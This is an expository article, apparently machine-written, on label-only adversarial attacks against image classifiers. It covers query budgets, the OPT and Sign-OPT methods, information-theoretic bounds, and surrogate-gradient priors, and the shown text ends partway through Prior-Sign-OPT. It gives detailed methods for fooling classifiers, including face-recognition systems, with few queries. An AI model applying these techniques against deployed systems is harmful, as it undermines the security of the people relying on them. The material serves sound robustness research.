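# Decision-based adversarial attacks: the cost of seeing only labels, and what surrogate models can save

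## What a decision-based attack can see and what it tries to do

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier err, using only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker submits an input, reads the label, alters the input slightly and submits it again. Researchers build such attacks largely to measure how robust classifiers are. The main obstacle is the number of queries the search needs, because each label provides little information.

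### Images, labels and small changes

Most of this work concerns image classifiers such as VGG-19, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Its input $x$ is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes $d = 150{,}528$ numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$ for every class $i$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these scores are very often not probabilities.

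*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network that can recognise a tiger cat but answers "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values, while a person still sees the same cat. The altered picture is an adversarial example. Other kinds of model also have this weakness. In a guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples back to work on linear spam filters in 2004.

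Researchers usually measure how small a change is by its distortion, which is a norm of the difference between the two pictures. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 150,528 values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ distortion of about 3.9, whereas switching one colour value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice, and Li and colleagues report that some researchers now look for more realistic measures.

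An untargeted attack succeeds when the cat photo gets any wrong label, even a fairly harmless one such as "tabby". A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "dalmatian". This is harder because the search must reach the region of that one class rather than whichever of the 999 wrong classes is nearest.

### What comes back from a query

The classifier under attack is called the target model, and attackers differ in how much access they have to it. To illustrate what each kind of attacker would see, suppose VGG-19 scores the cat photo at 0.62 for tiger cat, 0.21 for tabby and 0.05 for lynx (invented numbers), with the rest spread over the other classes.

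| Access to the target | What the attacker gets for the cat photo | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | All scores, plus the gradient: how each score responds to each of the 150,528 values | Gradient-based |
| All scores | 1,000 numbers | Score-based |
| Top-k scores | "tiger cat 0.62, tabby 0.21, lynx 0.05" (k = 3) | Score-based |
| Top-1 label | "tiger cat" | Decision-based |
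| No queries | Nothing | Transfer-based |

If brightening a few pixels lowers the tiger-cat score from 0.62 to 0.61, an attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped. An attacker who sees only labels gets "tiger cat" both before and after, and cannot tell whether the change helped, did nothing or made matters worse.

Every row below the first is a black-box setting. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them partly by these levels of feedback. Its example of label-only access is a face-recognition tool that reports only match or mismatch. An attacker might see all scores from a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where queries are unlimited and only the weights are hidden. The opposite extreme is a malware author who cannot query the victim's detector before sending the file. When queries are possible, their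 number is often capped by rate limits, fees or the wish to avoid suspicion, and this cap is the query budget.

### Why study an attacker who sees only labels

The name "decision-based" comes from Brendel and colleagues, who made these attacks a separate category in 2017 because, they argued, real applications rarely expose confidence scores. They also argued that some defences work by disrupting the gradient, or the numerical estimate of it that scores allow, and that an attack that uses neither is more likely to get past them. Their third reason was that label-only attacks, unlike transfer-based attacks, require no knowledge of the target's architecture or training data.

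Label-only attacks on linear and similarly simple classifiers date from the 2000s. Before the Boundary Attack, other researchers had also trained a substitute network on labels obtained from the target. This worked on handwritten digits but had not been shown to scale to natural photographs. The Boundary Attack, a random walk along the surface where the label changes, was new because it did scale to them.

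The first argument does not hold up very well for general image-labelling services. Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on Clarifai, a commercial service that returned confidence scores, but withheld the scores from the attack. Suya and colleagues consider access to top-k scores the most likely setting for attacks on deployed classifiers. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, its Vision service labels a photograph of an alley "Street" with a score of 0.87 and "Snapshot" with a score of 0.85. The service returns up to ten scored labels by default. Still, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the final label. The claim is more convincing for the recognisers, because their users need only a yes or a no.

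A better reason to study the label-only setting is that an operator who worries about attacks can stop publishing scores, whatever services return today. Label-only attacks show how much more effort an attacker then needs, and so how much protection hiding the scores provides.

The definition has stayed stable. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the attacker an oracle, such as an online service, that returns the top-1 label and nothing about architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities. *GuidedRay* (2026) also denies the attacker access to the training data, and specifies that adding a defence to the target does not change the attacker's access.

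### Two formal goals

Decision-based and score-based attacks solve different problems. Write $x$ for the original photo, $y$ for its true label, $x'$ for a candidate and $t$ for the chosen label in a targeted attack. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, state the decision-based goal in this general form:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x') = 1.$$

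The indicator $\Phi(x')$ equals 1 if the model gives $x'$ a label that meets the attacker's goal (any label but $y$, or exactly $t$) and 0 otherwise. The attacker has both images and can compute the distance between them directly, so it needs queries only to check the constraint.

That check has two outcomes, and the outcome changes only at the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Every query near the clean cat photo returns "tiger cat", so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from a picture that already has the desired label, however little it resembles the cat. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw random noise until the network labels it as something other than a tiger cat. For a targeted attack, they start from a real photo of a dalmatian, which the network labels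 correctly. The search then moves the picture towards the cat while keeping the label. In their example, after about 10,000 queries a person sees only a cat and the network still returns "dalmatian".

A second way to write the same goal turns it into a search over directions. Let $\theta$ be a direction in the space of images, and let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial point along it:

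$$g(\theta) = \inf\left\{\lambda > 0 : \Phi\!\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) = 1\right\}.$$

If the ray never meets a suitable label, $g(\theta)$ is infinite. The attack now looks for the $\theta$ with the smallest $g(\theta)$. As Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, $g$ varies continuously with direction, at least locally, so methods for smooth optimisation apply. However, finding one value of $g$ takes several queries.

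A score-based attack works inside a fixed distortion limit $\varepsilon$ and starts from the clean photo. In the untargeted case it solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \max\left(0,\; f_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x')\right).$$

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For the cat photo it is 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41, and the attack stops when it reaches zero. A targeted attack instead uses the highest score among the classes other than $t$ minus the score of $t$. Every query gives the attacker a new value of the margin, so the attacker can tell whether the attack is making progress long before the label flips.

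A decision-based attack that is stopped early still has a picture with the wrong label, though perhaps an obviously altered one, whereas a score-based attack stopped early has a nearly unaltered picture that the network may still label correctly. The two can be compared fairly only under a common rule for success. *GuidedRay* includes such a rule in its problem statement. The attacker receives a distortion limit, a query budget and one or more reference pictures of the target class, and must get under the limit before the queries run out.

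### What a surrogate can supply

A surrogate model is a classifier for the same task whose weights the attacker holds. If the target is VGG-19, the surrogate might be ResNet-50, another ImageNet network that anyone can download. Computing the surrogate's gradients requires no queries to the target. Early attackers had to train a surrogate on the target's answers, and *SurFree* (2020) repeats the criticism that this takes a considerable number of queries before producing a single adversarial example. For photographs, ready-made networks make this training unnecessary. Suya and colleagues warn that such networks may not be available in other fields, especially security-critical ones. They also warn that a downloaded model trained on data similar to the target's implicitly gives the attacker some of the benefit of that data.

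The simplest use of a surrogate is transfer. The attacker runs a gradient-based attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting picture to the target unchanged, hoping both networks make the same mistake. They often do, and NIST cites several studies in which different models learned intersecting decision boundaries. But Ma and colleagues note that success is inconsistent, and an attacker who relies on transfer alone has no feedback to help correct a near miss. Targeted attacks transfer less readily. According to Li and colleagues, an early method that trained its own substitute did fairly well on untargeted attacks but poorly on targeted ones, and later work improved targeted attacks by attacking several surrogates at once.

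A surrogate can also guide a search that does query the target. A surrogate prior is a starting point or search direction taken from the surrogate. With a fixed prior, the surrogate is trained before the attack begins, and the target's outputs never change its weights. The prior direction can still change during the attack. Ma and colleagues compute a new gradient on the surrogate at every step, for the direction the search has reached. The usefulness of a prior direction depends on its alignment $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between it and the target's true gradient. At 1 the two point the same way, and at 0 the prior gives no information about the true direction. The attacker cannot compute $\alpha$ directly because the target's gradient is hidden.

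Combined attacks, which Suya and colleagues call "hybrid" attacks, use both a surrogate prior and queries. Suya and colleagues distinguish those that use the surrogate to improve the search from those that use the target's answers to improve the surrogate or reweight a group of surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) takes the reweighting approach. It generates a picture that fools a weighted mixture of a fixed set of surrogates and uses its queries to adjust the weights, so the search has one dimension per surrogate instead of 150,528 dimensions. Attacks that follow a surrogate's gradient also need a prior weight, which is how strongly to trust that gradient against evidence from queries. Several earlier label-only methods set this weight by hand, while Ma and colleagues measure it with extra queries.

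### How to score an attack

Papers on decision-based attacks often report the mean distortion at a given query budget. The experimenter runs the attack on many images, stops each run at, say, 5,000 queries, and averages the distortions reached. Ma and colleagues do this for 1,000 images at budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, and up to 20,000 for targeted attacks. Comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead, because the attack with the lowest mean distortion after a few queries may not have the lowest after many.

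The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack gets below a set distortion within the query budget. For $\ell_2$ attacks on ImageNet, Ma and colleagues set the threshold at $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, or about 12.3 for a VGG-19 input. Spread evenly, a distortion of that size changes every colour value by about 3 per cent of the full brightness range. If the altered cat photo has a distortion of 15 after 2,000 queries and 9 after 5,000, the attack counts as a failure at the smaller budget and a success at the larger. A stricter threshold would lower the success rate of every attack, so rates from papers with different thresholds are not comparable.

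Zheng and colleagues report the success rate together with the average and median number of queries. The average can be well above the median because images far from the decision boundary take more queries under many kinds of query-based attack, and a few such images can raise the average. Query counts should also be reported with the success rate, because if the average covers only successes, an attack that fails on every difficult image will appear to need few queries. Brendel and colleagues used a different score, the median squared $\ell_2$ distortion divided by the number of input values. It measures how small a change the search can eventually find, but not how many queries the search takes.

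## Theory: how much one label reveals

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. Near a clean photo, a small random change rarely flips the label. If the chance of a flip were 1 per cent, the answer would carry about 0.08 bits on average, and the real chance is usually much smaller. Label-only attacks become efficient when they query points at the decision boundary, where either answer is plausible, but reaching the boundary and staying there also takes queries.

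### A flat objective with jumps

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, explain the difficulty by computing the loss that a gradient-based attack minimises from labels instead of scores. With scores, the margin for the cat photo is 0.41. An attacker who sees only the label "tiger cat" has to treat it as a score of 1 for that class and 0 for the other 999. The margin, cut off at zero, is then 1 wherever the network answers "tiger cat" and 0 everywhere else, so its slope is zero except at the boundary, where the margin jumps.

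Score-based attacks can estimate a slope by finite differences, dividing the change in loss between two nearby points by the distance between them. On a step function this gives zero for almost every pair of points. Cheng, Le and colleagues regard minimising such a function directly as a combinatorial search that is almost impossible with so many variables. Their attack, OPT, instead minimises the boundary distance $g(\theta)$, a real number that the attacker can work out from labels.

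### Measuring the boundary distance

The distance $g(\theta)$ usually changes gradually with direction. In small two-dimensional examples, Cheng, Le and colleagues find that it is continuous even for a gradient-boosted decision tree, a classifier with no useful gradient.

Ma and colleagues prove that $g$ has a gradient under fairly mild conditions. Write $h(\theta,\lambda)$ for the margin at distance $\lambda$ along $\theta$. The margin must be a smooth function of the picture, the network must classify the clean photo correctly, the ray must reach an adversarial region, and the margin must still be changing as the ray crosses the boundary. Then

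$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\lambda)}{\partial h/\partial\lambda}\quad\text{at } \lambda = g(\theta).$$

Therefore, the changes of direction that lower the margin fastest at the boundary also shorten the distance fastest. The last condition fails when a ray only grazes an adversarial region. A slight turn can then make the ray miss the region, and $g$ jumps to the distance to whatever lies behind it.

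The attacker evaluates $g$ by binary search. Suppose a picture with a wrong label lies at distance 64 from the cat photo. The attacker queries the point at distance 32. If the label there is still "tiger cat", the boundary lies between 32 and 64, and otherwise it lies between 0 and 32. Each query halves the interval. Ma and colleagues stop at a precision of 0.0001 on ImageNet, which here takes 20 queries, since $64/2^{20}$ is about 0.00006. Halving finds a point where the label changes, but not necessarily the nearest one, so for the first direction Cheng, Le and colleagues move outwards in small equal steps until the label changes and then start halving, which takes more queries.

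Neighbouring directions take fewer queries to search. If the old distance was 10, OPT queries the new ray at 10 and then moves in or out by 1 per cent at a time until the label changes. At best this takes two queries and leaves an interval 0.1 wide. Ten halvings then bring the interval below 0.0001, for a total of 12 queries. A search usually takes tens of queries, according to both Ma and colleagues and *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019).

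Larger pictures also require more precise estimates of $g$. In OPT's convergence theorem, the permitted error in $g$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d$ with everything else fixed. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 colour picture from CIFAR-10 ($d = 3{,}072$), which adds five or six halvings to every search.

### What an ordinary gradient costs

No attacker can afford to test all 150,528 directions at every step, so attacks sample a few at random. Ma and colleagues use $q = 200$ for each gradient estimate. For each sampled direction $u_i$, the finite-difference method computes

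$$\frac{g(\theta+\sigma u_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a small number. This approximates the slope of $g$ along $u_i$. The gradient estimate is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its slope.

An attacker who sees scores can do the same for the margin with 201 queries, one at the current point and one per direction. An attacker who sees only labels needs a binary search for each of the 201 values, which takes 2,412 queries at 12 per search or 4,020 at 20 per search. OPT uses only 20 directions per step, which still takes at least 252 queries and gives a much noisier estimate.

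### The sign trick

Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by asking only whether a new direction is better or worse than the current one. This takes a single query. The attacker already knows $g(\theta)$, say 10, and queries the new ray at exactly that distance:

$$x + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta+\sigma u}{\|\theta+\sigma u\|}.$$

If the network mislabels this point, the boundary on the new ray lies at 10 or closer, so the turn was an improvement and the sign of the change in $g$ is −1. If the network still labels it "tiger cat", the boundary lies farther out and the sign is +1. The +1 would be wrong if the new ray had already passed through a separate adversarial pocket, but Ma and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for small enough turns. Because the point is almost exactly on the boundary, the two outcomes are about equally likely, and the query yields close to one bit.

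The gradient estimate is now the sum of the directions multiplied by their signs:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u_i)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_i.$$

With 200 directions, it takes 200 queries plus one binary search for $g(\theta)$, or 212 to 220 queries in all. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses binary answers, but it estimates the gradient direction at a point on the boundary instead of optimising over rays.

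The trick requires a precise measurement of $g(\theta)$. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1/388$, so a random turn changes $g$ by only about 1/388 as much as an equal turn along the gradient. If the error in the measured distance exceeds that change, the sign is not useful for estimating the gradient.

### How accurate a sum of signs is

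Replacing slopes with signs discards the size of each slope. Ma and colleagues calculate the loss. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine similarity between the estimate $v$ and the true gradient. For $q$ random directions at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

Let $\beta_i$ be the cosine between $u_i$ and the gradient. The signs turn every direction uphill, so each one contributes $|\beta_i|$. The sum of the signed directions has length $\sqrt{q}$, which gives $\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt q}\sum_i|\beta_i|$. Squaring $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ produces $q$ terms $\beta_i^2$, each with mean $1/d$, and $q(q-1)$ products $|\beta_i||\beta_j|$, each with mean $2/(\pi d)$. Adding these means and dividing by $q$ gives the formula. The theorem assumes that $g$ has a gradient at $\theta$, that $\sigma$ is small enough for curvature not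 to matter, and that every sign is correct.

With exact slopes, the estimate would be the projection of the gradient onto the span of the sampled directions, and no combination of those directions aligns better with the gradient. Its mean squared cosine with the gradient is $q/d$. For 200 directions, the two estimates compare as follows, with the square root of the mean squared cosine in brackets.

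| | $d = 3{,}072$ | $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slopes | 0.065 (0.26) | 0.0013 (0.036) |
| Signs only | 0.042 (0.20) | 0.00085 (0.029) |

A cosine of 0.029 means an angle of 88.3 degrees, so on ImageNet the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Xu and colleagues use the same formula to rescale the estimate so that it equals the true gradient on average, and at these settings the scaling factor would be about 1,180. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, gradient-estimating attacks need large budgets and struggle in high-dimensional spaces, and these numbers support that. But even exact slopes would improve the angle by less than half a degree.

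Using only signs loses so little because the slopes along random directions follow a bell curve centred on zero, and most of what matters about such a slope is its sign. By Ma and colleagues' formula, the sign trick lowers the cosine by a fifth, though they write that it significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate. With 2,412 queries, an attacker can measure either 200 nearly exact slopes or 2,400 signs, and the signs give 7.6 times the squared cosine.

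Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way of decoding the signs, which finds the shortest vector that agrees with all of them by a fixed margin. It performed about as well as the plain sum. This is to be expected, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, and when they are exactly at right angles the shortest such vector is the plain sum.

An attacker needs 314 signs to match 200 exact slopes. For large $q$, the ratio of signs to slopes approaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. This ratio fails only when $q$ approaches $d$, because exact slopes in all $d$ directions recover the gradient completely, while signs in those directions give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is only about 0.80. Few attackers can make anywhere near $d = 150{,}528$ queries for one picture.

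### Where the rest of the cost lies

The squared cosine is the right quantity to compare because the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to it. If the gradient of $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, a standard bound guarantees that a step of the best length lowers $g$ by at least $\gamma^2\|\nabla g\|^2/(2L)$. For the same guarantee, a label-only attacker on the boundary needs about 57 per cent more directions than an attacker with exact slopes. If label-only attacks turn out to need many times more queries than score-based attacks, most of the difference must have another source.

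Choosing the step length may account for some of the label-only attacker's extra queries. OPT and Sign-OPT both try several lengths at each step, and a trial can require a new value of $g$. The table below assumes five trials per step and 12 queries per search. It also includes 12 queries for the label-only attacker to measure the starting distance. The attacker with scores needs one query for each of these evaluations.

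| Exact slopes | Queries with scores | Signs for equal accuracy | Queries with labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 88 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 206 | 314 | 386 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,571 | 1,643 | 1.6 |

With 200 directions per step, the searches and the weaker estimate together less than double the number of queries needed. This fits the remark by Cheng, Singh and colleagues that their line search takes relatively few queries. With only 10 directions, this overhead accounts for most of the queries. Label-only attackers therefore have a reason to test many directions per step, while attackers with scores can take a small step after a few queries and adjust their direction more often.

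The other candidate is the distant starting point. Ma and colleagues begin some untargeted attacks by choosing the best of 100 random directions. This takes at least 100 queries, but moving back towards the clean photo takes longer. A flat boundary is a useful test because one can work out the whole attack by hand. Let $r$ be the shortest distance from the photo to the boundary. A ray at angle $\varphi$ to the shortest route meets the boundary at a distance of $r/\cos\varphi$ from the photo. For a typical random direction in 150,528 dimensions, this distance is about $388r$, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

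On a flat boundary, the attacker can collect $q$ signs at that remote point and then turn straight to the estimated direction. The new distance is about $r\sqrt{\pi d/(2q)}$. Bringing it under $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, the success threshold that Ma and colleagues use, takes about $1{,}570\,r^2$ signs, or $1{,}000\,r^2$ exact slopes from scores. The dimension cancels because the threshold grows with it. If the boundary is at distance 1, the attacker needs about 1,570 labels or 1,000 scores, and at distance 2 about 6,280 or 4,000. Finding the boundary adds only a few dozen queries, so a distant start adds little to the total when the boundary is flat, and the ratio of labels to scores stays close to $\pi/2$.

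Real decision boundaries are curved, which is probably why label-only attacks need so many more queries. A score-based attacker measures the gradient at the clean photo and stays close to it. A label-only attacker first measures the boundary far from the photo, where its orientation may be largely unrelated to its orientation nearby. The attacker therefore has to approach in stages and estimate a new gradient at each one. Each stage takes 272 queries (200 signs, five trial steps and one measurement of the distance), so a budget of 5,000 allows 18 stages. The theorem describes the accuracy of a single stage but cannot predict how many stages a real network requires. The role of curvature is inferred from this arithmetic, and the measured gaps between label-only and score-based attacks can support or undermine that inference.

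### What general results on comparisons add

The sign trick turns labels into comparisons, since each query tells the attacker which of two directions has the smaller $g$. Mathematicians had studied optimisation from comparisons before anyone applied it to classifiers. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, consider an unknown function of $n$ variables and a source that reports, sometimes wrongly, which of two points has the lower value. If every answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, no method can guarantee an expected error below

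$$c_1\exp(-c_2\,T/n)$$

after $T$ comparisons, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. To keep this floor at the same height, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of variables.

They also show that when the function values carry Gaussian noise, the lower bound on the error is of order $\sqrt{n/T}$ whether the method sees the noisy values or only which of two is lower. Their comparison-based algorithm achieves this dependence on $T$, but its error can be larger than the bound by a factor of up to $n$. The matching order of the two lower bounds agrees with the modest factor of $\pi/2$ on the boundary.

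The agreement is weaker support than it looks. A deterministic classifier returns scores without noise, and Jamieson and colleagues note that methods using noise-free values can converge almost as fast as methods using gradients, up to a factor that depends on the dimension. Over a long search, a precise score may therefore be considerably more useful than a comparison. Their results also concern strongly convex functions, which have a single minimum, whereas $g$ for a neural network can have many local minima. The lower bounds still apply to wider classes that contain these functions, but only for the worst case, so they do not establish that the boundary of VGG-19 is equally hard to search.

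Jamieson and colleagues also work out how many comparisons it takes to choose a step length using comparisons alone. Finding the best point on a line to within $\eta$ takes about $2\log_2(256L\Delta/(\tau^2\eta^2))$ error-free comparisons, where $\Delta$ is the possible improvement and $\tau$ and $L$ bound the curvature from below and above. With $L$, $\tau$ and $\Delta$ all equal to 1 and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 43 comparisons. Their algorithm repeats this search for every direction it tries, whereas Sign-OPT does one line search for every 200 directions.

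A way round the dependence on dimension exists when the gradient has a simple structure. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, treat each comparison as a one-bit measurement of the gradient, meaning the sign of its product with a random direction. They then recover the gradient's direction with one-bit compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing. For a fixed accuracy this takes a number of comparisons proportional to

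$$\frac{s\log(2d/s)}{(p-1/2)^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a comparison is correct, and $s$ measures how concentrated the gradient is. The result covers any gradient whose absolute entries sum to at most $\sqrt{s}$ times its Euclidean length, which includes any gradient with only $s$ non-zero entries. For $s = 1{,}000$ and an ImageNet picture, the numerator is about 5,700 instead of 150,528, although an unknown constant multiplies it. If one comparison in ten is wrong at random, the denominator makes the required number of comparisons 1.56 times as large. The optimisation method built on this estimator again assumes a convex function. *ComPO* (2025) exploited the same kind of sparsity in using comparisons to align language models with human preferences.

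The gradients of image classifiers may be concentrated in smooth changes, in which case dimension reduction helps. The results above do not show that the gradients are concentrated in a few pixels. Suppose an attacker searches only $k$ dimensions, which contain a share $\rho$ of the gradient's squared length. The theorem of Ma and colleagues then gives a squared cosine of $\rho/k$ times the same bracketed term as before, so the restriction helps when $\rho$ exceeds $k/d$. For changes at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, $k$ is 3,072, and $\rho$ needs to be only a little over 2 per cent.

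The convergence guarantee for Sign-OPT itself is too loose to say much about real attacks. Cheng, Singh and colleagues assume that $g$ is smooth, that its gradient is bounded and that the noise in the estimate is symmetric with a single peak. After $T$ steps with $Q$ directions each, they bound the expected gradient length by a quantity of order

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T}+\frac{d}{\sqrt Q}.$$

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With 200 directions on an ImageNet image, the second term is about 10,600, ignoring constant factors. Cai and colleagues interpret the analysis as requiring on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For ImageNet, $d^3$ alone is about $3\times10^{15}$, while actual attacks use thousands of queries.

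### Lower bounds on attack queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many label queries any attacker must make. Their attacker has unlimited computation and complete knowledge of the task and the learning algorithm, but does not know the training data or any random choices made in training. After the queries end, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every input that causes at least half the errors an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

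Their main theorem uses a counting argument. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can reach at most $2^q$ different rules. If each rule works against only a small share of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs many rules to choose from, and therefore many queries. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on a synthetic task in the plane, this gives a lower bound proportional to the number of training examples. For quadratic neural networks on synthetic data arranged in spheres, the bound is proportional to $d$. Neither bound applies directly to the attacks described here, which alter one photo at a time and can keep querying until they succeed.

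The same counting argument works for a single photo if the boundary is flat and every orientation is equally likely beforehand. At most a fraction $e^{-dc^2/2}$ of all directions have a cosine of $c$ or more with the shortest route. To have an even chance of ending on one of them, an attacker needs at least $dc^2/(2\ln 2) - 1$ yes-or-no answers. Under the success threshold of Ma and colleagues, this is about $720\,r^2$ queries, compared with $1{,}570\,r^2$ for the sign trick. On a flat boundary, no better use of labels could save much more than half of the sign trick's queries. An attacker can beat the bound only by knowing something about the orientation in advance, for example from a surrogate's gradient.

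## Theory: what a surrogate gradient should add

A surrogate's gradient can help a label-only attacker if it lies closer to the target's gradient than a random direction does. That is a low standard, since in 150,528 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.0026. Ma and colleagues show how to obtain a suitable gradient from a surrogate and calculate how much it should improve the attacker's gradient estimate. Whether the improvement justifies the extra queries depends on the alignment $\alpha$, which is an input to their theory.

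### From the surrogate's boundary to a prior

The ideal prior would be the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance. The attacker can find that distance by binary search, but backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's gradients, cannot pass through the search's yes-or-no comparisons. The formula for $\nabla g$ in the previous section avoids this problem, because the gradient of the boundary distance is proportional to the gradient of the class margin $h(\theta,\lambda)$ at the boundary, and the attacker can compute the margin directly on a surrogate.

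Suppose the target is VGG-19, the surrogate is ResNet-50 and the attack is untargeted. The attacker follows the current direction $\theta$ on ResNet-50 and finds, by binary search, the distance $\lambda_0$ at which the label stops being "tiger cat". The attacker then holds $\lambda_0$ fixed and differentiates ResNet-50's margin with respect to $\theta$. Write $\bar\theta$ for $\theta$ scaled to length 1 and $m$ for the surrogate's margin as a function of the picture. The chain rule gives

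$$\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\lambda_0)=\frac{\lambda_0}{\|\theta\|}\left(I-\bar\theta\bar\theta^{\top}\right)\nabla m(x+\lambda_0\bar\theta).$$

This is the ordinary gradient of the margin at the surrogate's boundary, without its component along the ray. That component drops out because lengthening $\theta$ does not change its direction. Other distances also give a gradient, but only $\lambda_0$ makes it proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance. The gradient's length does not matter because the attack rescales the prior to length 1.

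None of this takes queries to the target, but it takes time. For 10,000 queries on one image against ResNet-101, Ma and colleagues measured 112 seconds for Sign-OPT and 240 seconds for a version that adds a ResNet-50 prior at every step.

### When the ray misses the target class

A targeted attack starts with the ray from the cat photo through a real photo of a dalmatian. If both the target and the surrogate recognise the dalmatian, the ray reaches that class on both. The search then turns the ray to shorten the distance to the dalmatian class, checking each turn against the target's labels. These checks don't involve the surrogate, so the ray may stop reaching the dalmatian class there. If it does, the surrogate's boundary distance is infinite and has no gradient.

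Ma and colleagues get around this by choosing a substitute class. Suppose the dalmatian region begins at distance 10 on VGG-19. The attack looks up ResNet-50's label one unit farther along the ray, at 11, and finds "English setter". It then computes the prior with English setter as the target class. If ResNet-50's label at that point is still "tiger cat", the attack uses the first other label it finds within a distance of 200. Either way, the prior may describe a shorter route to the wrong class.

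Misses of this kind are probably common. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) maps the labels that five ImageNet networks give across a plane through a photo of an anemone fish. One axis is VGG-16's gradient and the other is a random direction. Each network gives at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane, so a ray within it would miss almost every class. The map covers only one photo, but the paper also measures how often networks agree on a wrong label. When a picture altered along VGG-16's gradient fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in only 13 to 35 per cent of cases.

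### Combining priors with random directions

With $s$ surrogates, the attacker has $s$ priors and adds $q-s$ random directions. The attacker then tries to find the combination of these $q$ vectors that lies closest to the target's gradient.

The attack first makes the vectors perpendicular to one another by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. It keeps one prior as it is, subtracts from the next vector any component along that prior, rescales the remainder to length 1, and continues through the list. The priors come before the random directions, so the random directions lose the overlap. Call the resulting priors $p_1,\dots,p_s$ and the resulting random directions $u_1,\dots,u_{q-s}$. The best available estimate is then the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span:

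$$v^*=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left(\nabla g^{\top}p_i\right)p_i+\sum_{i=1}^{q-s}\left(\nabla g^{\top}u_i\right)u_i.$$

Each bracket is the slope of $g$ along one direction.

Random directions in high dimensions hardly overlap, but priors from related networks can, and without orthogonalisation the attack would count their shared part twice. For example, if two priors each have a cosine of 0.03 with the true gradient and 0.2 with each other, together they capture 0.0015 of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.0018 if they were perpendicular. In the formulas below, $\alpha_i$ is the alignment of the $i$-th prior after orthogonalisation.

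Measuring the exact slope in every direction would take a label-only attacker too many queries, so Ma and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the projection, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT.

### Prior-Sign-OPT: one bit per direction

Prior-Sign-OPT replaces every slope with its sign, for priors and random directions alike. An estimate from $q$ directions therefore costs the same as in Sign-OPT. With one prior and a large $d$, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

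$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt q}\left[|\alpha|+(q-1)\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}\right].$$

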